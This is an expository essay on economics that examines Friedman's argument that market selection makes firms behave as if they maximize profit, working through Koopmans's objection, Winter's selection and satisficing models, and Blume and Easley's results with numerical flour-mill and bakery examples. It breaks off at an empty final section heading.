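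The paragraph is the subject of Jack Vromen's chapter "Friedman's selection argument revisited", in a 2009 collection of essays on Friedman's work that is also called *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. The argument is worth treating separately from the general rule about predictions because different evidence bears on it. Under either interpretation, Friedman needs selection to actually happen in markets. An economist can check that without asking managers what they think, by looking at which firms grow, which close and whether firms change their methods.

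Friedman claimed only that firms behave as if they maximize "under a wide range of circumstances". He need not hold that managers calculate, or that every firm maximizes at every moment. He also does not claim in the selection paragraph that markets are efficient.

### Koopmans's reply and the best answer to it

Koopmans made a second objection in 1957, this time to the selection argument. Friedman makes profit maximization plausible by pointing to the penalty for departing from it. But if that penalty is the reason for believing in maximization, Koopmans wrote, economists should "postulate that basis itself". They should start from firms that differ, let them grow and fail, and work out what follows. Profit maximization would then be a result of the model, and economists could see in which circumstances it holds.

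Alchian's wage example illustrates what such a model could add. Some bicycle workshops need six hours of labour per bicycle, and others, which use more machinery, need three. Suppose the machine workshops make 10% of the bicycles when wages rise, and their output then grows by half each year relative to everyone else's. At the start, the average bicycle takes 5.7 hours. If every firm maximized and could switch methods immediately, the average would drop to three. Under selection, the machine workshops have only 20% of the market after two years, and the average is 5.4 hours. They need about eleven years to reach 90%. An economist who assumed maximization would correctly predict the direction of the change and where the industry ends up, but would be badly wrong about employment two years after the wage rise.

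Blume and Easley split the market selection hypothesis into two claims. The first is that markets weed out firms that don't maximize profits. The second is that, once those firms are gone, the market behaves as conventional equilibrium theory predicts. They read Koopmans as attacking the second claim. In his paragraph, Friedman argues only for the first, but economists who assume profit maximization to predict prices generally need the second as well.

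The best answer on Friedman's side is that a summary can be useful without being exact. He pointed out that physicists have a more general theory of falling bodies that accounts for the air, but often don't use it because the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort. Perhaps maximization summarizes the conditions for survival well enough for many of the questions economists ask. Predicting whether a permanent tax will raise the price of cigarettes, for example, doesn't require a model of how each manufacturer grows or fails. The answer is most convincing when a change affects all the firms in an industry, firms have time to enter and leave, and the question is more about the direction of the effect than its size.

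Friedman's argument does not justify every use of the profit-maximization assumption. He warned that a hypothesis that works for one purpose may fail for another. His example was basing-point pricing, in which sellers quote delivered prices as if they had all shipped the goods from the same place. A theory that correctly predicts where this practice will appear may still be no good for predicting whether prosecutors will find enough evidence of a conspiracy. Similarly, the random workshops in the discussion of Becker responded to a tax as maximizers would but earned less than they could have.

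The answer also depends on knowing where the summary stops working. Friedman accepted this in principle, and called a statement of the circumstances in which a formula works "an essential part of the hypothesis". For falling bodies, the theory of air resistance provides much of that statement, so a physicist can tell without a test that the formula won't work for a feather. For the leaves, Friedman said he didn't know the circumstances. For firms, he said only that the hypothesis holds in "a wide range" of them, and a model of selection like the one Koopmans asked for is the obvious way to find out how wide.

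## Winter's 1964 account of when selection fails

Alchian, Enke and Friedman all argued in words. Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, built simple formal models of an industry, much as Koopmans had asked. In these models, profit-maximizing firms can take over the industry, but only under strict conditions, several of which Friedman's paragraph omits.

The paper came from a Yale dissertation that Winter began in 1959. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, calls its subject the "Friedman conjecture", meaning Friedman's selection argument. He thought there was already substantial evidence that detailed studies of firms would not find maximization.

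### Rules and actions

Winter distinguished a firm's decision rule from the action it takes on a particular day. Markets reward or punish firms for their actions, but selection requires lasting differences between firms, which come from their decision rules.

The distinction matters because different rules can produce the same action. Suppose some flour mills are too small to affect the price of flour, and making *q* tonnes a day costs a mill *q*²/2 dollars. One more tonne then costs about *q* dollars, so the most profitable output in tonnes equals the price in dollars. A maximizing mill always makes that amount. A fixed-output mill makes ten tonnes whatever the price. A contrary mill makes 20 tonnes minus the price, so it produces more when flour gets cheaper. Their daily profits are:

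| Price per tonne | Maximizing mill | Fixed-output mill | Contrary mill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| $9 | $40.50 | $40 | $38.50 |
| $4 | $8 | −$10 | −$64 |

At $10, all three mills make ten tonnes and earn $50, so competition at that price gives none of them an advantage, however fierce or prolonged it is. If the price then falls to $4, the theory predicts that output will fall by 60%. Only the maximizing mill cuts its output by that much, to four tonnes. The fixed-output mill still makes ten and loses $10 a day, while the contrary mill raises its output to 16 and loses $64.

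So after years of competition at $10, every mill could be making exactly the right amount of flour, even though hardly any would respond correctly to a new price. This is a serious problem for the as-if claim, because economists mostly use the profit-maximization assumption to predict how firms will respond to changes.

Winter noted in 1975 that firms can have rules they use only in particular conditions. Such rules may go untested for a very long time. A mill's plan for a failed harvest has no effect on its profits until a harvest fails, so a run of good harvests can't select for a good plan.

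### The selection equilibrium

*Innovation and Organization* describes how Winter modelled Friedman's argument. Each firm has its own rule for setting output and price, and some of the firms follow the maximizing rule. Firms that make a profit reinvest it and grow, firms that make a loss shrink, and firms that break even stay the same size. The industry comes to rest in a "selection equilibrium", in which every remaining firm earns exactly zero. (Profit here means what remains after all costs, including a normal return on capital.)

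We can get such an equilibrium in the flour industry if we add $50 a day to each mill's fixed costs and let firms grow by opening more mills of the same kind. A mill that makes ten tonnes now breaks even at $10. At any higher price, successful firms open new mills until the extra flour brings the price back down.

This supports much of what Friedman said. At a price of $12, a mill can survive with any fixed output between about 5.4 and 18.6 tonnes. Even if nobody in the industry understands why, that range narrows as the better firms expand and the price falls, until at $10 only an output of exactly ten tonnes avoids a loss.

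But the fixed-output and contrary mills also make ten tonnes at that price, so they survive too. Competition has therefore selected the profit-maximizing output without selecting the rule that maximizes profit at other prices. *Innovation and Organization* illustrates Winter's result with three rules that all break even at the equilibrium price, only one of which is the maximizing rule.

Selection is also weak close to the equilibrium. At a price of $10.10, a mill can make anything from about 8.7 to 11.5 tonnes without a loss. A price that is 1% too high therefore lets mills survive even if their output is as much as 15% wrong.

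### What has to be true for maximizers to take over

Friedman's conclusion needs five conditions, which come from the assumptions of Winter's model and the problems he found with them:

1. Conditions vary enough to expose rules that work only in some of them.
2. Some firms follow the maximizing rule, and they expand when it makes them a profit.
3. The rule stays more profitable than its rivals as the firms that use it grow.
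4. Entry and exit do not keep restoring poor rules.
5. New conditions last long enough for growth and failure to change the industry.

The model assumes that some firms maximize. If all the mills were fixed-output or contrary, a fall in the price to $4 would favour the fixed-output mills, and an economist might mistake their success for the success of the maximizing rule.

Selection also requires maximizers to expand, which raises their market share and lowers the price. A wasteful mill that always makes 18 tonnes a day earns $4 a day when the price is $12 a tonne, but would lose $32 a day at $10. If the owners of the better mills spend their profits on country houses instead of expanding, the price stays at $12 and the wasteful mill stays open.

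Growth can undermine a successful rule, even for a single firm. Suppose a mill's owner follows the rule "expand whatever is profitable". At a price of $12 a tonne, the mill earns $4 a day making six tonnes, and $22 a day if it doubles its output in the same building. The owner then follows the rule and doubles output again, to 24 tonnes, and the mill loses $50 a day.

Winter was more concerned with how growth changes prices. Suppose no firm in an industry has the maximizing rule, but some happen to take the most profitable action and expand. As they buy more inputs, those inputs may become more expensive, and the action may stop being the most profitable. For instance, workshops that always build bicycles from scrap steel may have the lowest costs while there are few of them. Once they have bid up the price of scrap, new steel may be cheaper, but they would keep using scrap when a maximizer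 would switch.

Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, point out that the models in which Winter and Nelson found support for the as-if claim avoid this difficulty. In these models, prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology, so one type of firm is always the fittest. Nelson and Winter themselves warned that the ranking of decision rules by profit may change with market conditions.

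The condition about entry is easy to underestimate. Suppose that maximizing firms grow two percentage points a year faster than the rest, and that newcomers, all with poor rules, add 1% to the industry's capacity each year. If *s* is the maximizers' share of capacity, then

change in *s* per year ≈ *s* × [(1 − *s*) × 2% − 1%].

The share stops changing when *s* is 50%, so the maximizers never get beyond half the industry even though they do better every year. If the newcomers add 2% or more, the maximizers' share shrinks towards zero. Selection can also fail when good firms close for reasons unrelated to profit, such as an owner's retirement.

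In the earlier example based on Alchian's argument, the good rule was held back because the firms using it never expanded. Here the firms using the good rule do expand, but selection still fails.

### Why ordinary price changes select so weakly

Winter argued that a price change drives out poor rules, such as the mills' fixed output, only if it is large and lasts long enough. Prices change all the time, but he thought it quite uncertain whether real markets meet these requirements.

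The mills show how demanding they are. At a price *p*, a fixed-output mill earns less than a maximizing mill by

(*p* − 10)² / 2.

When the price falls from $10 to $9, the fixed-output mill therefore earns only 50 cents a day less than the maximizer. When it falls to $4, the mill earns $18 a day less. The loss grows with the square of the price change, so small fluctuations make little difference.

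Large changes also tend to correct themselves. Suppose half the mills maximize profit and half produce a fixed output, and buyers permanently cut their total spending on flour by a fifth. The price drops to about $8.60. Including fixed costs, each maximizing mill loses $13 a day and each fixed-output mill loses $14, so the fixed-output mills close slightly faster. Each closure raises the price, and when a fifth of the mills have closed, the price is back at $10 and selection stops. By then, the maximizers' share has risen from 50% to about 50.2%.

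That figure doesn't depend on how quickly mills close, as long as both types close in proportion to their losses. Bringing the maximizers to 90% would take around 300 swings of this size, up or down. Even if spending fell by 72%, enough to push the price down to $4, the maximizers would end up with only about 56%.

These numbers depend on the cost curve, and selection would work faster in an industry where producing the wrong output costs more. But in many industries, a bad year probably hurts good firms almost as much as poor ones, and it ends when enough firms of either type have left.

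*Innovation and Organization* adds that if the environment changes too much and too fast, firms may be too uncertain to find the profit-maximizing action. Selection works best when changes are big enough to expose poor rules and rare enough for the industry to adjust to each one, and there is no particular reason to expect markets to change this way.

Researchers who study organizations have found similar problems. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) reviews models by Carroll and Harrison in which competition takes a very long time to approach its final state and stronger strategies often fail to replace weaker ones that became established early. It also describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which performance depends on skill and luck. If luck persists from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme, selection can favour the less skilled firms. This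 is a worse failure than in Borel's coin game, where skilled players were still more likely to survive.

### When calculating costs money

Suppose now that the maximizing mill must spend $3 a day to watch the market and calculate its best output. Leaving fixed costs aside, it earns $47 at a price of $10, while the fixed-output mill earns $50. The fixed-output mill has more to reinvest, so it outgrows the maximizing mill.

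In the selection equilibrium, the fixed-output mills hold the price at $10, where they break even. The maximizing mills lose $3 a day at that price and eventually disappear.

By the formula above, the fixed-output mill's mistake costs it more than the $3 a day the maximizing mill spends on calculating only if the price is below about $7.55 or above about $12.45. If the price is $10 on most days and $4 on the others, the maximizing mill earns more on average only if the price is $4 on more than one day in six.

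Winter suggested in a 2016 essay that managers who want profit may do well to leave daily operations on "automatic pilot" most of the time, because they have more important things to attend to. On that view, a firm that never calculates its marginal cost is not necessarily badly run.

This makes it harder to say which mill is the maximizer. In *Optimisation and Evolution*, Hodgson (1994) re-examines Winter's conditions and extends Winter's critique, arguing that it is not obvious what maximizing means in an evolutionary setting.

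At $10, all three mills are maximizers if the term means a firm that makes the best output at the current price. Under a stricter definition, which requires a rule that gives the best output at every price, only the maximizing mill qualifies, and selection removes it when calculation is expensive. An economist could instead define the maximizing rule as the one that earns the most after the cost of following it. The fixed-output mill would then be the maximizer for as long as the price stays close to $10.

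That last definition preserves the claim that selection favours maximizers but makes it much less useful. An economist can no longer predict what such a mill will do at $4 just by comparing the price with marginal cost. The economist also needs to know what calculating costs and which prices the mill has had to survive while using its rule.

Even if everyone agrees on the best rule, firms that use it may lose to firms that are better at something else. Winter argued in 1991 that a very good solution to one of a firm's problems can make up for its blunders elsewhere, and that those blunders then spread as the firm succeeds. Suppose a fixed-output mill saves $20 a day because it is on a river. It will earn more than an ordinary maximizing mill at every price between about $3.70 and $16.30, even if the maximizer's calculations cost nothing. As the owner opens more riverside mills, the poor output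 rule spreads too.

Profit maximizers can also fail when conditions change. *Innovation and Organization* reports a 1986 simulation by Witt in which the profit-maximizing firms were the most profitable but less likely to survive than adaptive firms that followed rules. The maximizers operated close to the optimal scale and had too little margin when demand changed unexpectedly. The result shows that a firm can be too well adapted to the conditions it expects. It is weaker evidence against Friedman than it looks, because a firm that maximized expected profit and knew demand was uncertain might well have kept some spare capacity.

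### Do firms inherit their behaviour?

Winter's emphasis on lasting rules raises a more basic doubt about whether firms can evolve. He wrote in 1975 that without a causal link between the characteristics of one generation and those of the next, "there could be no natural selection and no evolution". Genes provide that link for organisms, but what provides it for firms is less clear.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues that companies copy themselves too poorly to evolve in any interesting way. His argument uses an equation named after George Price:

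change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic).

Covariance measures how far two things vary together. If we score each mill as 1 if it is a maximizer and 0 if it isn't, the average is the maximizers' share. If fitness means growth, Price's equation then gives essentially the market-share equation from the start of this report. But it assumes that each generation passes the characteristic to the next. DNA copying makes about one error per 100 million bases in each generation, whereas a company's spin-off resembles its parent only loosely, partly because much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who can't be duplicated. Yudkowsky calculates that a gene with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread, and he thinks companies would be no more than ten generations into their evolution even with perfect copying.

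Yudkowsky accepts that bankruptcy makes competent companies more common among those we see. He compares this to the night sky, where we are less likely to see short-lived stars. Long-lived stars don't pass their stability on to new stars, so nobody expects stars to develop complicated organs for burning longer. He concludes that the complex features of companies come mostly from human intelligence, and that bankruptcy adds only "a handful of additional bits".

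A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. If one firm in eight survives, selection supplies at most three bits, enough to pick one rule out of eight equally common ones. That is far too little to design a car factory, but it could be enough to choose between a few ways of setting prices that someone has already thought of.

The main weakness of Yudkowsky's argument as a reply to Friedman is that Friedman only needed firms that already behaved like maximizers to displace the others. He didn't need selection to build anything complicated. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post makes a similar point, that a single step of selection can have dramatic results if it multiplies a rare type that already exists. Yudkowsky's argument works much better against the idea that competition could have produced the maximizing rule in the first place.

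Growth can also substitute for inheritance, because a company that opens a new mill takes its rule there. New managers may copy the rule poorly, because they forget things or have ideas of their own, but the copying doesn't need to be nearly as accurate as DNA's. Suppose maximizing firms again grow two percentage points a year faster than the rest, and each year 0.1% of their mills slip into the fixed-output habit. The maximizers still end up with 95% of the industry. If 1% slip each year, they end up with half, just as they did when poor firms kept entering. If 2% or more slip, they disappear from the industry. So internal growth can replace inheritance if the error rate is well below the growth advantage, which can be a demanding requirement when the advantage is small.

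The other substitute is imitation. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post objects that companies copy each other's successful ideas without anything like biological reproduction. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) apply the Darwinian concepts of variation, replication and selection to firms, treating habits and routines as what firms replicate.

Imitation can spread a good rule much faster than growth can. Suppose 10% of firms each year look at another firm chosen at random and copy its rule if the rule is better. A good rule used by 1% of firms at the start would spread to 90% in about 70 years. Growth took about 370 years in the first section's example, with returns of 10% against 8%.

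Real firms may copy less readily than that. A commenter replying in the same discussion cites statistical quality control, which W. Edwards Deming and others promoted to American manufacturers from the 1930s to the mid-1980s, and says that few companies adopted it. This is only a blog comment, but it is a reminder that a better method doesn't spread just because it is public.

Imitation has a deeper problem, which follows from Winter's distinction between rules and actions. *Innovation and Organization* observes that an outsider who repeatedly sees a firm take action A can't tell whether its rule is "if B occurs, do A" or "if C occurs, do A". Suppose the most successful mill in the district maximizes profit and makes ten tonnes a day when the price is $10. An imitator who studies it at that price will naturally decide to make ten tonnes a day, and so become a fixed-output mill instead of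 a maximizing one.

Imitation can therefore spread the right action through an industry while making the right rule rarer. An imitator who hires the mill's manager, or watches the mill through several price changes, is more likely to learn the rule. But this again depends on conditions varying, so imitation doesn't remove the main difficulty Winter identified.

### Winter's later view of the argument

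Winter accepted that selection can work. In *Competition and Selection*, Winter (1987) complains that economists have mostly used the selection argument as a "crutch" for theories based on optimization and equilibrium. In a revised entry with the same title, Winter (2008) describes the claim that firms must maximize or die as an informal summary of a class of theorems. The theorems are valid but need strong assumptions, and he thinks selection models are valuable because they make those assumptions visible.

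Economists who favor the maximization assumption have a reasonable reply. *Innovation and Organization* reports Paul Krugman's 1996 argument that maximization and equilibrium are a useful fiction for organizing our thinking, and that evolutionary biologists use the same fiction even though they know selection is a process. If the fiction is good enough for biologists, perhaps economists shouldn't worry so much about the details.

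In his 2016 essay, Winter accepts that a false theory can be a good engineering approximation. But he wants a theory of "when profit maximization is a reasonable working assumption and when not", which Friedman had called essential but never supplied for firms. Biologists can test the fiction of maximization against what they know about inheritance and selection, but Friedman's successors usually leave out this step for firms.

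Winter also worries about successful predictions that don't distinguish between theories. In one of his examples, a mainstream economist invites a sceptic to look for hundred-dollar bills on the pavement. There won't be any, as mainstream theory predicts, but an evolutionary economist would predict the same. He thinks critics should accept such predictions and interpret them differently. In the flour industry, finding that every mill makes ten tonnes at $10 would be a success of this sort, while a large change in the price would be a real test.

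He is also fairly critical of his own early models. He writes that he chose the firms' rules mainly to make the industry easy to analyse, with little concern for how accurately they described real firms. Meanwhile, Richard Cyert, James March and Herbert Simon at the Carnegie Institute of Technology were studying how businesses make decisions. They found that large firms set prices and outputs by standard operating procedures and local problem-solving rather than by comparing all the alternatives each time. But they said little about what happens when such firms compete. Winter reviewed Cyert and March's 1963 book and began to wonder what a selection model would look like if its firms followed realistic rules. That question eventually led to his work with Nelson.

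By 2016 Winter thought the deepest problem with profit maximization was its assumption that firms know all their options. The owner of the flour mill can compare every possible output because the mill's cost curve is known. Real firms have to discover or invent many of their alternatives, and which ones they find depends on their experience and on what other people have already developed. They also have to stop looking at some point. A firm can't choose the most profitable action if nobody knows all the available ones, so Winter considered some form of satisficing unavoidable, meaning that a firm settles for a good enough result. He had already proved in 1971 that satisficing firms can still bring an industry to the competitive outcome under suitable conditions.

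## Winter's proof that satisficing firms can reach the competitive result

In Winter's 1964 models, maximizers could take over an industry only if some firms already followed the maximizing rule. Winter's *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (1971) dropped that assumption. Its satisficing firms keep their current way of working while results are good enough and look for another only when results are not. Winter analysed a competitive industry first in the orthodox way and then as a selection process among such firms. He proved that the process can lead to the orthodox result, a competitive equilibrium in which markets clear and every firm, taking prices as given, maximizes profit.

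The proof relies on a few firms that keep searching even when they are satisfied. Winter called them the innovating remnant.

### Why firms have to search

In a 1967 talk, reissued as *Toward a Neo-Schumpeterian Theory of the Firm* (Winter 2004), Winter was already attacking the assumption that firms know all their options. He contrasted a manager who orders "production plan B-17" and gets roughly what he expects with a company president who asks the research director whether cryogenics could make popsicles cheaper and has little idea what will come of it. Most techniques lie between these extremes. Winter's main example was baking, where having all the ingredients for a cake is not the same as knowing how to bake one.

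Nelson (1972), who was developing these ideas with Winter, argued in *Issues and Suggestions for the Study of Industrial Organization* that a theory of such firms would need one account of what makes a firm expand or contract and another of what makes it change its decision rules. Satisficing is a simple account of what makes a firm change its rules.

### The theorem in a town with ten bakeries

A simplified model of this kind shows how the theorem works. Ten bakeries sell identical cakes, and each oven bakes ten cakes a day. Buyers want 400 cakes a day at $10, 600 at $8 and 800 at $6, with another 100 for every dollar off the price. The assumptions are:

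1. **Techniques.** There are three recipes, which cost $10, $8 and $6 a cake, including a normal return on the oven. These costs don't depend on how many cakes the town bakes.
2. **Search.** A bakery that is losing money has some chance each month of finding any of the recipes, and adopts what it finds if that is cheaper. Other bakeries keep the recipe they have.
3. **The innovating remnant.** There is always at least one bakery that has some chance of finding any of the recipes even when it is not losing money.
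4. **Expansion.** A bakery that makes a profit has some chance each month of adding an oven. One that breaks even stays the same size.
5. **Exit and entry.** A bakery that is losing money has some chance each month of closing an oven. When a bakery has closed its last one, someone else can open in its place with any recipe that would make a profit.

Under these assumptions, the town is certain to end up with 80 ovens, all using the $6 recipe, and to sell 800 cakes a day at $6 each. An economist who assumed that every bakery maximized profit would predict the same result, although no bakery has ever compared the three recipes and picked the best.

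The proof has two steps. One is to show that the town's bakeries can stop changing only when they all break even at a price of $6. If any bakery is making or losing money, it will eventually change its size or its recipe. If they all break even at $8 or $10, the remnant will eventually find a cheaper recipe.

The other step is to show that the town gets there. From any starting point, a possible chain of events leads to the resting point. The remnant finds the $6 recipe and adds ovens, the price falls, the other bakeries lose money until they find the recipe or close, and the number of ovens reaches 80. The town has only finitely many possible arrangements, because nobody adds ovens once the price is below $6. So there must be some number of months *m* and some probability *ε* above zero such that, wherever the town starts, it has at least a probability *ε* of arriving within *m* months.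 The chance that it has still not arrived after *k* such stretches is at most

(1 − *ε*)^*k*,

which shrinks towards zero as *k* grows. Mathematicians call a process like this a Markov process, because the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state.

The theorem guarantees little about speed. By the same formula, if *ε* is 1% and *m* is 24 months, the chance that the town has not reached the competitive result after 200 years could be as high as 37%.

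### Why the remnant is indispensable

Suppose each of the ten bakeries has six ovens and uses the $8 recipe. Together they sell 600 cakes a day at $8 and break even. Because none of them is losing money, without a remnant nobody searches, and the $6 recipe is never tried. The market has no excess profits or idle ovens, and price equals cost, as the theory of competition predicts, but the cakes cost a third more than they need to.

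Now suppose one bakery has a 1% chance each month of trying the $6 recipe. The average wait is 1/0.01 = 100 months, or more than eight years. Half of such towns would get the recipe within 69 months, but one in twenty would still lack it after almost 25 years. If all ten bakeries had the same chance, the average wait would be about ten and a half months.

Once one bakery has the recipe, the others can follow quickly. Its growth pushes the price below $8, so the others start losing money and have to search. If each has a 10% chance a month of finding the recipe, half will have it in about seven months, provided they stay open. The first bakery therefore matters mostly because it makes satisfied rivals start searching.

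An industry can sometimes reach the competitive result without a remnant. Suppose five bakeries start with the $10 recipe and five with the $8 one. As the cheaper bakeries expand, the other five lose money and search. If each is equally likely to find the $8 recipe or the $6 one, the chance that all five settle for $8 is only one in 32. But they might close before they find anything, and once every surviving bakery is breaking even at $8, the town will stay at $8 unless it has a remnant.

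### Who pays for the experiments?

The theorem assumes that the remnant is always there, but its survival is open to question. If experiments cost $300 a month, a bakery that would otherwise break even at $8 loses that amount each month and spends $30,000 over the average wait for a discovery. The calculating flour mill had the same problem. During the long wait, selection works against the firms that the theorem needs.

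The reward may not make up for it. With six ovens and the price still at $8, the $6 recipe earns an extra $3,600 a month, which would repay the $30,000 in a little over eight months. If rivals copy the recipe and drive the price down to $6 within three months, the discoverer earns at most $10,800. Firms therefore have less reason to look for a good recipe the faster rivals can copy it.

In real industries, some people experiment anyway, including founders spending their savings and firms with profits from another business. Most of them presumably hope to get rich. The theorem doesn't require anyone to maximize profit, but Penrose's complaint about Alchian still partly applies, because the most believable remnant consists of people who want more profit than they have.

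A further difficulty arises if the bakery that discovers the recipe keeps it secret. It could drive out the other bakeries, stop at 60 ovens, charge just under $8 and earn almost $1,200 a day. If it instead keeps adding ovens while each cake still makes a profit, as the model assumes, it ends up with 80 ovens and earns only a normal return. The town then gets the competitive price only because the bakery doesn't maximize profit.

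The assumption that a search can turn up any recipe is also a strong one. In Nelson's version of satisficing, firms start with small changes to what they already do. If every path from the $8 recipe to the $6 one passes through a version that costs $9, a bakery that adopts only improvements will never reach the $6 recipe, like Alchian's grasshopper stuck on its rock. The remnant therefore has to include a firm willing to try a very different recipe.

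### Nelson and Winter's selection equilibrium

The chapter on static selection equilibrium in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* examines selection without search. As in Winter's 1964 models, firms keep fixed rules, and the industry comes to rest when they all break even and no firm waiting to enter has a rule that would make a profit. Blume and Easley explain that the as-if claim holds at this resting point.

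To see what this requires, suppose every bakery now has the $6 recipe, with $4 going to ingredients and $2 to the oven. The oven costs the same whether or not the bakery lights it. Each bakery also needs a rule for how many ovens to light. The best rule is to light all of them whenever the price is above $4, because any cake sold for more than its ingredients cost helps pay for the oven.

If every bakery had the $6 recipe but lit only half its ovens, the capacity cost of each cake would double from $2 to $4, and the town's price would settle at $8. For the equilibrium to match the orthodox one, some firm must therefore combine the cheapest technique with a rule that uses its capacity fully at the equilibrium price, and it must expand for as long as it makes a profit.

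As with the flour mills, a rule that gives the competitive result at one price need not give it at any other. Suppose that every bakery refuses to sell a cake for less than one and a half times the cost of its ingredients, and leaves ovens idle if it can't sell enough at that price. With ingredients at $4, the lowest acceptable price is $6, and the town's market settles exactly where orthodox theory places it. If the cost of ingredients then rises permanently to $5, the rule raises the lowest acceptable price to $7.50.

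| | Before the rise | Orthodox prediction | Bakeries with the markup rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price of a cake | $6 | $7 | $7.50 |
| Cakes sold a day | 800 | 700 | 650 |
| Ovens | 80 | 70 | about 81 |
| Ovens in use | 80 | 70 | 65 |

The orthodox economist correctly predicts that the price will rise and sales will fall, but the price increase is 50% larger than predicted. The economist also predicts that ten ovens will close, but the town ends up with about one more than before because the higher markup covers the cost of idle ovens. A single bakery with the best rule would bring about the predicted result by undercutting the others and expanding. But its rule gave it no advantage at the old price, so nothing guaranteed that such a bakery would still exist.

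The bakeries also illustrate Nelson and Winter's warning that the profit ranking of rules can change with market conditions. Suppose another recipe costs $6.50 a cake, with $5.50 for ingredients and $1 for a simpler oven. In normal times it is less profitable than the $6 recipe. But if the price drops to $4.50 in a slump, bakeries with the $6 recipe lose $1.50 a cake, while the others can stop baking and lose only the $1 oven cost for each cake they don't bake. At any price below $5, selection favours the $6.50 recipe. A long slump could therefore remove most of the bakeries with the $6 recipe, even though an economist would expect them to win.

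In that example the slump comes from outside the industry. Growing firms can also change the ranking, as the workshops did when they bid up the price of scrap steel. Nelson and Winter did not analyze this effect for a whole economy.

### What the theorem gives Friedman

Winter's theorem removes the need for Friedman's unstated premise that some firms already behave as maximizers would. An industry can reach the price and output that economists predict even if every firm is content to break even, as long as someone keeps experimenting and the other assumptions hold. This supports the claim that the industry as a whole behaves as if its firms maximized, the version Machlup mostly defended. The theorem also supports predictions about the effects of permanent changes. For example, a tax of $1 a cake raises the cost of every recipe equally, so satisficing bakeries that light all their ovens end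 up charging $7 and selling 700 cakes, as maximizers would.

Winter's proof supports Friedman much less on how firms behave before they reach the competitive result. Satisficing firms respond much faster to bad news than to good news. Suppose all ten bakeries use the $6 recipe, and a rise in the price of butter makes it cost $9, so the $8 recipe is now the cheapest. They all lose money, and if each has a 10% chance a month of finding the $8 recipe, the first will find it in about a month and a half on average. Suppose instead that cheaper sugar cuts the cost of the $10 recipe to $5. No bakery loses money, so only the remnant is searching, and the average wait is 100 months. A theory in which firms always choose the cheapest known recipe predicts an immediate switch in both cases.

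That difference also makes the theory testable. If firms satisfice, they should adopt new methods more often after losses than after equally large opportunities. But a maximizing firm might show some of the same pattern if its managers have more time to reorganize when business is bad.

The theorem also assumes a fixed list of techniques. Suppose a new recipe, 5% cheaper than the last, becomes possible every 50 months, and the remnant has a 1% chance each month of discovering the best one available. On average, 100 months will have passed since its last discovery, so the best bakery will be two recipes behind and the others further behind. Because the resting point keeps moving, the town's costs stay at least a tenth higher than they need to be.

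Nelson limited the argument in much the same way. He wrote that, with some caveats, survival arguments like Alchian's and Friedman's "seem to make sense" in a world without real change. He thought standard theory's picture of interchangeable firms could probably hold up, "if shakily", when change was smooth and predictable. But he saw no case for assuming that firms follow the economist's optimal rules when technology is changing rapidly. A firm in such an industry can't even count on being able to use a technique that its rivals have already mastered. Nelson's example was the industrialist Henry Kaiser's failure in the car business.

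*An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* simulates industries in which firms keep innovating, unlike the bakeries in equilibrium. Productive firms earn more, which makes further success more likely, while declining firms tend to keep declining. Even an industry that starts with many firms of equal size tends to become concentrated, especially if technology advances quickly. Concentration grows less when firms mostly imitate each other. An economist who assumed a competitive equilibrium would miss this concentration, because in that equilibrium no firm is big enough to affect the price.

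## Blume and Easley on firms that grow from their own earnings

In 2002 Blume and Easley modeled a whole economy to find out what happens when firms' growth changes the prices they face. Under fairly general conditions, firms that maximize profit outgrow those that don't. But the economy can behave very differently from the textbook one, and in one of their examples only the firms that waste resources survive.

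### An economy without banks

In the model, workers sell inputs such as labour, and each capitalist owns one firm. Production takes time, so a firm buys its inputs in one period and sells its output in the next. It can pay for the inputs only with retained earnings, because nobody can lend, borrow or invest in someone else's firm. Prices adjust every period until everything sells.

Winter's profitable firms automatically reinvested their earnings. In Blume and Easley's model, each owner decides how much of the firm's revenue to consume and how much to leave in the firm. The decision depends partly on the owner's discount factor, the weight given to satisfaction one period from now compared with satisfaction today. A patient owner has a discount factor close to one. Blume and Easley also make the strong assumption that owners foresee prices correctly.

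A firm counts as a maximizer if its decision rule earns as much revenue as possible from the money it has. This standard is weaker than ordinary profit maximization because a firm can't borrow to pursue a great opportunity.

### Which firms survive

Take two firms, A and B. Let *β* be the owner's discount factor and *R* the gross return on the last dollar invested, so that *R* is 1.10 when that dollar earns 10%. For each period, calculate

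*q* = (*β* of B's owner × *R* of B) / (*β* of A's owner × *R* of A).

The selection theorem concerns what happens when we multiply these ratios together. If

*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₜ → 0 as *t* grows,

then B's share of all retained earnings shrinks to nothing, and so does its owner's consumption.

If the two owners are equally patient, and A returns 10% and B 8% as in the first section, *q* is about 0.982 every year and the product shrinks towards zero. With one standard kind of preferences, owners always reinvest the fraction *β* of their revenue, and the product is then exactly the factor by which B's size relative to A's has changed.

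A difference in patience can reverse the result. If A's owner has a discount factor of 0.92 and B's has one of 0.95, *q* becomes (0.95 × 1.08)/(0.92 × 1.10), or about 1.014. The worse firm then grows faster, and after a century the ratio of the better firm's size to its rival's has fallen to about a quarter of its original value. Neither owner is making a mistake, since A's owner prefers to spend the money sooner.

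A maximizing firm drives out a rival, meaning that its owner ends up with all the wealth, if four conditions hold. The owners are equally patient, the rival's returns don't rise as it gets bigger, the maximizing firm never earns less than the rival from the same money, and again and again it earns more by at least some fixed percentage. The two firms can be in different industries, so a shipyard can drive out a bakery.

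But a firm that is the only producer of something people need can't disappear, however badly it is run. As it shrank, the price of its product would rise until the firm was profitable again. So selection works against waste mainly where another firm can make the same thing.

The results so far support Friedman. Blume and Easley also show that if all owners are equally patient and at least one profit maximizer uses each technology, any stable resting point of the economy is a competitive equilibrium. This does not establish that the economy comes to rest.

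### Two firms that never settle down

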